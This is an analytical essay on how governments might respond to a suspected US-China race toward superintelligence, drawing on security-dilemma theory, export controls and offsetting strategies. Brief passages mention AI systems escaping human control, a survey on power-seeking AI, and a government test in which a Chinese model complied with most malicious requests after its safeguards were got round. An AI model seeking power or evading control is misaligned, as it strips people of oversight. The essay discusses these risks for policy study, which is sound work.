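# How governments should respond to a rival's suspected AI race strategy when its intentions are uncertain

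## What a government has to decide, and why intentions are hard to read

A government with a powerful rival in artificial intelligence (AI) has to choose a policy before it knows what the rival is trying to do. Officials can see how much the rival spends on chips and data centres, what its leaders say in speeches, and how well its companies' models perform, but they have to guess its purpose from this evidence. The rival may have a race strategy, meaning a deliberate effort to build the most powerful AI before anyone else, even at extra risk. Waiting for proof could then leave the government dangerously far behind, but if the rival has no such plan, a hurried response could start the race that officials feared.

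The United States and China are the main case, and each has grounds to suspect the other. In June 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, and Senator Jim Banks voiced concern that China was eroding America's lead (Lucy Quaggin, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026). Chinese officials have ample reason for the same worry. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop the most powerful AI first, and President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but still think it far from clear that the two countries are racing.

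The prize in such a race is called either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive work; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Both go beyond frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. American officials, however, now use the word more loosely. On 29 September 2026, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence. A Chinese analyst searching American documents for signs of a drive to superintelligence will therefore find the word often, mostly referring to ordinary AI.

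### Why being first might matter

The argument for haste starts from the fact that AI systems already do part of the work of building AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, this feedback loop could accelerate progress sharply, a process that researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months could widen until nobody could close it. Rendall and colleagues list analysts' fears that a state in that position might strip a rival of its nuclear deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of safeguards built into AI hardware, describes how governments may take destabilising steps to stop others from starting such a feedback loop, or run risks in a rush to start their own.

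The first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of reaching AGI first rather than second, could be overwhelming or quite modest. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other writers expect any advantage to be short-lived because spies would copy it. Nobody can measure the first-mover advantage in advance, and a government's choice depends heavily on how large its officials think it is.

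### Capability, intention and strategy

Talk of an "AI race" usually runs together what a rival can build, what it wants, and who is steering. These need separate answers.

Capability is the most visible of them, but it is still hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and the tests that researchers use to assess it are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

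A rival's intentions are hard to read because different goals require the same resources. A state may want to lead economically by selling AI products, to spread AI through its factories and hospitals, or to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Only the last is a race strategy, but all three require chips, engineers and electricity, so a new data centre is consistent with any of these goals. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are racing along other axes of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy focus.

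The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, distinguishes misjudging a state's motives from misjudging its situation, and observes that officials who are unpleasantly surprised usually conclude that they misread the motives. If Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, efficient models, they may have little interest in superintelligence, or they may lack the chips to pursue it. American officials who mistook a chip shortage for a lack of interest would be surprised when the companies got enough chips and began pursuing superintelligence.

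Finally, a rival's strategy depends on who directs the effort. In the United States, private companies build the frontier systems, and the government increasingly depends on them to assess and control those systems, according to IANS. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements. A company's pursuit of superintelligence is therefore weak evidence of what the White House has decided. Foreign governments still cannot safely ignore it, because Washington could later take over the results.

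China blurs the line between company and state in another way. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", nominally commercial firms with military ties develop technology for both commercial and military use. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises the question of whether foreigners should treat a partnership with Alibaba or Tencent as commerce or as a security threat. Views within China also differ. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, while the AI company Zhipu was hoping to make its next model "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

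Past cases suggest that better intelligence work is unlikely to settle what a rival intends. Jervis notes that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the archives open. Before the First World War, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, argued at length over what Germany wanted, and it is still uncertain whether the answer that guided British policy was right. Governments have sometimes resorted to asking the adversary outright, as the United States did with Stalin soon after 1945. Even listening in on a rival's private deliberations might not reveal its intentions, because a rival that knew of the access could use it to deceive.

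### The security dilemma

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up in a contest that neither wanted. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, called this the security dilemma and traced it to the absence of any authority above the competing groups. Each group fears attack and acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations threaten the first group in turn. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the now standard wording, that the dilemma arises because many of the steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others.

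Jervis uses the naval rivalry before 1914 as one of his cases. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought the British navy was plainly defensive, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans saw that the same navy could seize their colonies and cut off their trade whenever the two countries quarrelled. Intentions can also change, since leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a state that reads its rival correctly has learned only about the present.

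How severe the dilemma becomes depends, in Jervis's account, on two conditions.

One question is whether offence has the advantage over defence. In the original military sense, this means that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. In an arms race, if fifty cents of defence cancels a dollar of attack and each side answers the other at that rate, a dollar of new arms draws a reply of fifty cents, then twenty-five, and the total stays below two dollars. If each reply has to be larger than the move before it, the total has no limit. An offensive advantage also rewards whoever strikes first, so a state cannot wait for unambiguous evidence before it reacts.

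The other condition is whether offensive and defensive measures look alike. When they look different, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by what it buys. For example, a line of forts with fixed guns cannot be used to invade a neighbour. When the measures look the same, a frightened state and an aggressive one acquire the same things, so a rival cannot tell from those acquisitions which kind of state it faces.

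It is uncertain whether AI meets the condition about offence. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points instead to Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults, and treats the question of which side AI will favour overall as unsettled. For general-purpose AI, the closest equivalent to striking first is reaching AGI first, and the value of doing so is just as uncertain. Believing that offence has the advantage can be dangerous even if the belief is false. Before 1914, European leaders thought that offence had the advantage and that whoever moved first could win quickly. This belief pushed them towards striking early, although trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defenders.

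The condition about appearances fits AI much better. The same skill lets a model find flaws in a rival's software and find and repair flaws in one's own, and the same data centre can serve office workers and military planners on the same day. At an interwar disarmament conference, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Jervis thought that too sweeping for forts and heavy tanks, and he was probably right, but it is a fair description of a frontier model. Some uses of AI threaten nobody, such as patching a hospital's computers, but the model used for the patching can also be used for attack.

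Combining the two conditions gives four worlds, and AI belongs in one of the two where offence and defence look alike. If offence also has the advantage, Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous". If defence has the advantage, the dilemma is milder, and states content with what they have can often all be secure at once. The level of arms spending is then a clue to a state's intentions, but a poor one for AI, because companies buy the same chips for profit.

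"Arms race" may not be the right term. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* sets out the view of Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, who argues that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology and that military spending on it falls far below the abnormal growth rates of real arms races. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma. If he is right, much of the danger still lies ahead, in how each side reacts to the other.

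### Two models, two opposite prescriptions

Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, set out two models of how such reactions lead to conflict. In the spiral model, hostility grows because states that mainly seek security misread each other's defensive steps. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from aggressive states that meet too little resistance. The First World War is the usual example of the spiral model and the Second World War of the deterrence model, although Jervis warned in 1988 that neither war fits its model closely.

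The two models make policy hard to choose because the same evidence supports opposite advice, depending on which model an adviser believes. Suppose Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and Beijing responds by investing heavily in its own chip factories. An adviser who believes in the spiral model sees a government afraid of being cut off, expects further controls to deepen that fear, and recommends reassurance. An adviser who believes in the deterrence model sees a government determined to race, expects any loosening to look like weakness, and recommends tighter controls. Both reason validly from their assumptions. In Jervis's view, the dispute between the two camps is basically about what the other state intends, which officials do not know.

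*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggests choosing between them by asking whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it, whether its demands are legitimate, and how strong it is. Threats are safest against a state that knows its own aims are aggressive, because such a state will take a concession as a sign of weakness. A state that sincerely believes it is the injured party may react to threats with fury, even if outsiders consider it the aggressor. The notes also suggest asking whether a concession is cumulative, meaning that it adds to the rival's power to take more. Advanced chips plainly are, because a chip sold this year can help train next year's models. Selling chips as a goodwill gesture therefore carries a risk that an invitation to a safety conference does not.

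A visible spiral also does not prove that two states have misunderstood each other. The United States and Japan traded threats and sanctions through the 1930s in what looks like a typical spiral, but Jervis argues that the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight rather than allow it. Stephen Van Evera points out in *Three Types of Spirals* that the security dilemma can also produce a spiral in which a state deliberately takes measures it knows are threatening, and clearing up misunderstandings would do little to stop that.

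### The two errors

A government that must act under this uncertainty can go wrong in two ways.

| | The rival is racing | The rival is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **The government races** | An open contest: the government keeps a chance of leading, and both sides take on the risks of haste | **Needless race:** the government takes on those risks for nothing and may push the rival into racing |
| **The government holds back** | **Misplaced restraint:** the rival may reach AGI first and dictate terms | Both sides keep time for safety work and the benefits of cooperation |

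A needless arms race can do more than waste money. During the Cold War Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive it would need the weapons, and if not, it would only have wasted money. Jervis replies that the wasted money matters less than the cooperation the two sides give up and the added danger of a war that neither had reason to fight. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to do further harm by shortening the time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people mean them to have, and by tempting developers to loosen their restraints. In the worst case, humans lose control of the AI systems they have built.

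This error is also hard to detect. If a rival that was not racing starts to race in response to the government's actions, officials will take this as confirmation that they were right.

Misplaced restraint is easier to recognise, though perhaps only once it is too late to correct. British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War began, thought Hitler was a statesman with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited that kind of Germany, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe". The equivalent with AI would be holding back while a rival gained a lead that let it disarm or coerce everyone else. How bad that would be depends on the size of the first-mover advantage and on whether the rival can control its AI. If it cannot, both the rival and the government that held back are in danger, and it is not obvious that developing AI faster would have saved either.

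To weigh one error against the other, a government needs estimates of the payoffs and of the odds that the rival is racing. It also needs a complete list of outcomes, which governments do not always draw up. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The author compared what would happen if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. Building looked better in each comparison, so the memorandum favoured it. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

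### Four responses

Jervis advises looking for policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumptions behind them are wrong. That means combining firmness with reassurance, and in 1988 he thought that neither statesmen nor scholars had fully worked out how to combine them. A government that suspects a rival of racing to develop AI has four main responses available.

Matching means speeding up one's own development, denying the rival key inputs, or both. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China are the leading example. These restrictions deliberately allow exceptions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Washington permits some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

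A government that offsets tries to make the rival's success less dangerous, through defence, resilience or deterrence, without trying to outrun it. For example, it might pay to repair software flaws in power grids and hospitals before a rival's AI can exploit them. The case for offsetting predates AI. Jervis argues that states which can survive being cheated have time and room for error, so they need not match every move or react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. Around 1950, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The disagreement over superintelligence is much the same.

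Negotiating means seeking limits or safeguards that both sides accept. IANS reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These are modest steps that don't limit what anyone may build.

Abstaining means declining to race, or slowing down, without waiting for the rival to agree. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

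In practice governments combine these options. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that cooperation with China on AI has to coexist with strategic competition, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*. American policy in late 2026 includes chip restrictions, licensed exceptions to them, and talks. Governments without frontier developers of their own can hardly match a rival's AI development, but they can strengthen their defences, press for an agreement, or decide how far to follow a larger ally. *High vs. Low AGI* describes European policymakers who resist American efforts to treat commercial AI as a security matter, citing the economic costs and the lack of any direct threat from commercial collaboration.

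A mixed policy is harder for a rival to interpret. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced, but an official in Beijing can conclude from the restrictions still in force that it has.

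## The case for matching the rival and keeping a lead

Supporters of matching base their case on the difficulty of reading a rival's intentions. They argue that if a government cannot know what its rival wants, and the rival's next leader might want something else, it should plan for what the rival is able to do. This idea is central to offensive realism, the theory the political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that states have no higher authority to protect them, that every great power can hurt the others, and that none can be sure the others won't. He concludes that a state is safest when it is by far the strongest, whether its rival is frightened or greedy.

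Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he thinks the United States must "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He did not think this effort had begun when he wrote the essay, but he expected it to start once AI was automating software engineering and earning enormous sums, because China's leaders would then understand what falling behind meant. He points out that Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. China could catch up by building faster, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms or finished models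 from poorly guarded American laboratories.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. He also fears that a dictator's victory would be permanent, because a dictator with an obedient robot army would no longer depend on soldiers and police who might refuse an order.

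On this view, a lead reduces the risk of the worst outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing but gives an example of why a government might do it. Suppose American officials think they would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they built one. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they expect would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build, despite the 10 per cent risk to human survival. But racing may change these estimates. If haste raised the risk of losing control of an American system from 10 to 25 per cent, holding back would be safer.

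A lead is also meant to leave time for caution. Aschenbrenner thinks the builders of superintelligence may have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute (chips and computing time) into alignment research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead, which a country could do if it were two years ahead but not if it were only two months ahead. In his plan, once an American victory was certain, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He expects any earlier treaty to fail, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent advantage.

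### From argument to policy

The top recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report was a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence that China was racing and wrote in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that there was none. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Yet commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely also found basic technical errors in the report, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

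This criticism weakens Helberg's claim more than the recommendation. A government can plan for what China is capable of without proof that China is racing today. But it needs to be honest about whether it is claiming that China is already racing or only that it might start, because the public might accept far greater risks in the first case.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, relies on private companies rather than a government project. It aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and spread American AI abroad. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's goals of removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers" and achieving "global AI dominance", and find little sign that it cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because a lead improves safety only if the government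 that holds it wants to use it for that purpose.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes a more cautious case for staying ahead. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Washington has left loopholes in the controls open and Chinese models are a few months behind. China makes up for that gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap, adequate systems to poorer countries.

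Anthropic fears a close contest partly because it pressures companies to release models without proper testing and makes governments hesitant to regulate. It also argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but these figures come from others and are easy to check.

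### Denying the rival chips

Export controls are Washington's main tool for slowing China's AI progress. American rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to Chinese companies wherever they operate. The controls are meant to widen the American lead in two ways. A laboratory with fewer chips trains weaker models, and it runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to use each chip more efficiently. If AI systems take over more of the research, the side with more chips should widen its lead faster.

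Anthropic cites figures that suggest a very large gap in chip production. In one analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The Huawei comparison covers only the two companies' production, but Chinese laboratories also use imported, smuggled or rented chips.

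Those other sources are large. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the *Financial Times*, which Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The rules did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Chinese laboratories also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models, though several of the laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

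In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the rental gap. Its new rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

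The rule shows how far denial depends on other governments. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies can qualify for an exception. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These countries are not racing to superintelligence, but they have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips. The American government was also divided. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. When it announced the rule, the department stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

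In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, even though it restricts how many H200s a Malaysian data centre can rent to a Chinese company. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it is better than what China can make. The 750-chip limit implies that each H200 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a format common in AI work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives half that figure for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

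The sale of H200 chips to China is hard to defend for a government that believes it is in a race. Supporters often argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban would push them to develop their own. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the controls began. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Another worry is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Anthropic accepts that they have innovated, but argues that finding efficient methods takes a lot of compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), calls it "actively suicidal" to respond to strong Chinese models by selling China the compute to build better ones.

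### How large the lead is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date an American model first matched the current score of the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download). On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By this method the gap grows every day until the next Chinese release and then drops, so an estimate depends on the date it was made.

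Other methods give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla compared models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months for September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. Mowshowitz thinks benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models and guessed in July that Kimi K3 was about six months behind.

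These figures compare publicly available models. American companies may have stronger models they haven't released, which would make the true lead longer, but Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models closed, which would shorten it.

By Aschenbrenner's standard, the United States has very little lead to give up. On most of these estimates, a six-month pause would use up all of it. The lead in models is surprisingly small given that Nvidia is making roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Anthropic blames the loopholes and distillation, and expects the lead to grow once Washington deals with both. The lead may also be small because knowledge of how to build these systems spreads quickly whatever governments do. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country will hold a decisive lead for long.

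The next year should help settle this. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as American companies also make their models harder to distill. If the gap has not widened by late 2027, it will be hard to keep arguing that the loopholes are the reason.

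### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race, and the simplest is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and China has excellent engineers and cheap, abundant energy. If China is not already racing, American officials might even bring about their own country's defeat by persuading it to start. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that presenting AI as a fight for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

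War is another danger. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can. A race would also raise the stakes of any crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, and could tempt a nuclear power that was falling behind to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues are careful not to overstate the risk of a deliberate attack. Most politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. That could change quickly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

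They worry most about losing control of the AI itself, and winning the race would not help with that. Racing encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can spot mistakes. It also lets the least cautious developer decide what gets built. If ten laboratories judge a system too risky to build and an eleventh disagrees, the eleventh builds it. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Officials who see defeat as intolerable might accept a very high risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

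There is some evidence that rivalry weakens caution. When Kimi K3 briefly topped a coding leaderboard in 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued against slowing US AI development with excessive regulation. Trump boasts that America is ahead but has not treated its lead as a reason to slow down. If officials resist safety rules whenever the lead shrinks and see no need for them when it grows, they will never use the lead to improve safety.

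### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman make a more ambitious criticism, arguing that the racers' own assumptions, if accepted, lead to the opposite conclusion. They say racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But a Chinese government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could spy on the project, in which case the United States would not keep its lead, or attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. Better security against spies would make an attack more likely. In one war game about such a race, the players who fell behind regularly turned to military force.

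The United States could escape this problem if China did not grasp what was happening, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could also try to hide the project, but a project this large uses so much electricity and equipment that it would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a contest so close that neither side had time for safety.

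The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the danger coming and could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Rapid improvement also leaves engineers the least time to develop methods of control, and a system strong enough to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if its makers did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so a race meant to save democracy could end in a coup. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint if each can trust the other to keep to it.

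To avert war, Aschenbrenner wants America to offer China a settlement once an American victory is certain. He chose that moment partly to avoid a desperate last attack. But China's strongest reason to attack would come before then, and to accept the offer it would have to trust an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. Aschenbrenner's own argument assumes that nobody can rely on a rival's intentions. If that justifies Washington in racing, it also justifies Beijing in rejecting the offer or racing as well.

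It is also unclear what a winner would do with its lead. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, or sell China the technology, or it could enjoy a year of rapid growth and then face a rival with its own AGI. Anthropic proposes using the time to repair software, strengthen alliances and set rules from a position of strength. These uses are sensible, but they would not stop China from building AGI a year or two later.

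Anthropic's version of the case withstands Katzke and Futerman's criticism better than Aschenbrenner's. Anthropic describes a long contest with no finish line, in which being ahead helps, so its case does not need to assume that one breakthrough would decide everything. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general technological advantage. Anthropic's more modest case supports tighter chip controls, better security at laboratories and action against distillation, because these can lengthen the lead without making American companies move faster. It offers much less support for removing safety rules at home. If being second would be harmful but survivable, a government has little reason to accept a serious risk of losing control of AI to be first.

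## The case for offsetting: making a rival's success less dangerous

Offsetting aims to keep a country safe even if a rival gets ahead in AI. If the rival could not use a breakthrough to disarm or coerce the country, its government could misjudge whether the rival was racing and the country would still be safe. Officials would have to answer other questions instead, such as whether their missile submarines could stay hidden and how fast the power grid would recover from a cyberattack. Those questions are hard too, but a government can study its own submarines and power grid more directly than a rival's intentions.

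### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at the American think tank RAND, offer the fullest plan of this kind in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster, above all a ruinous war with China, ahead of winning the race.

The name comes from nuclear strategy. A country whose forces could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to fire at the first warning of one, because it could still retaliate afterwards. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller models the strategy on a change between the 1950s and the late 1960s. At first the superpowers feared that a surprise attack would disarm them. By the end both had arsenals that could survive a first strike, and crises became less intense. Frelinger adds that the system became more tolerant of errors and misunderstandings.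 Misreading the other side's intentions was less likely to be fatal, even though neither government had learned to read them.

For AI, the first task is to make American data centres, power supplies, models and research teams harder to disable. Mueller set out the options in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A government can intercept attacks, hide important sites, strengthen buildings and software, and keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries. These measures would reduce the damage from an attack, which would also give an attacker less reason to try.

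The targets are currently large and easy to find. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused outages across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. Hosting another country's AI infrastructure therefore exposes a government to attack by some of that country's enemies.

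The second task is to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller expect AI to advance faster in some fields than in others, so they want the United States to be able to adapt quickly. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique of the strategy, they propose a new agency to speed up work on countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch for destabilising uses of AI abroad.

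Frelinger and Mueller do not offer a way to win the race or slow it down, so a government could adopt their strategy while racing, negotiating, or holding back. They compare the transition to shooting the rapids in a boat, where much of the skill lies in staying upright, and they think governments have little control over the current. They also reject preventive attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure.

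Offsetting would not be cheap. *Analytical Evaluation Report* doubts the claim that riding out the transition would cost relatively little, and Mueller's own chapter supports that doubt. He writes that many defences are expensive, that a government pays for most of them in advance, and that they could slow its own AI progress. Partial protection may be worth little, since an attacker can pick whatever the defender left exposed. The companies that own the data centres may also refuse to sacrifice efficiency for a threat they don't believe in.

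Software may be the hardest part to defend. The Wire China's *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived* (2026) discusses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in operating systems and web browsers. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and a large organisation can take months or years to update its old systems, so even the country with the best model stays exposed. This is a reason to plan for recovering from attacks as well as stopping them. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) proposes making the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover the central goal of AI policy.

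A more basic objection is that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country might survive one shock and then face a rival whose abilities were growing faster than it could adapt. This is a serious problem, and *Analytical Evaluation Report* calls it the strategy's greatest unresolved weakness. Frelinger and Mueller expect a longer and more uneven transition, but nobody can be sure of that. The strategy would be much safer if some form of protection held even against a far more capable AI.

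### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

James Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons provide such protection. He thinks even a superintelligence would be unlikely to let one country conquer another that had well-protected nuclear forces. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its vast superiority, the United States has not even been able to make North Korea stop developing the weapons. An AI that produces more wealth and better armies may therefore not be enough to overcome even a small nuclear force.

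To escape this, the owner of an advanced AI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

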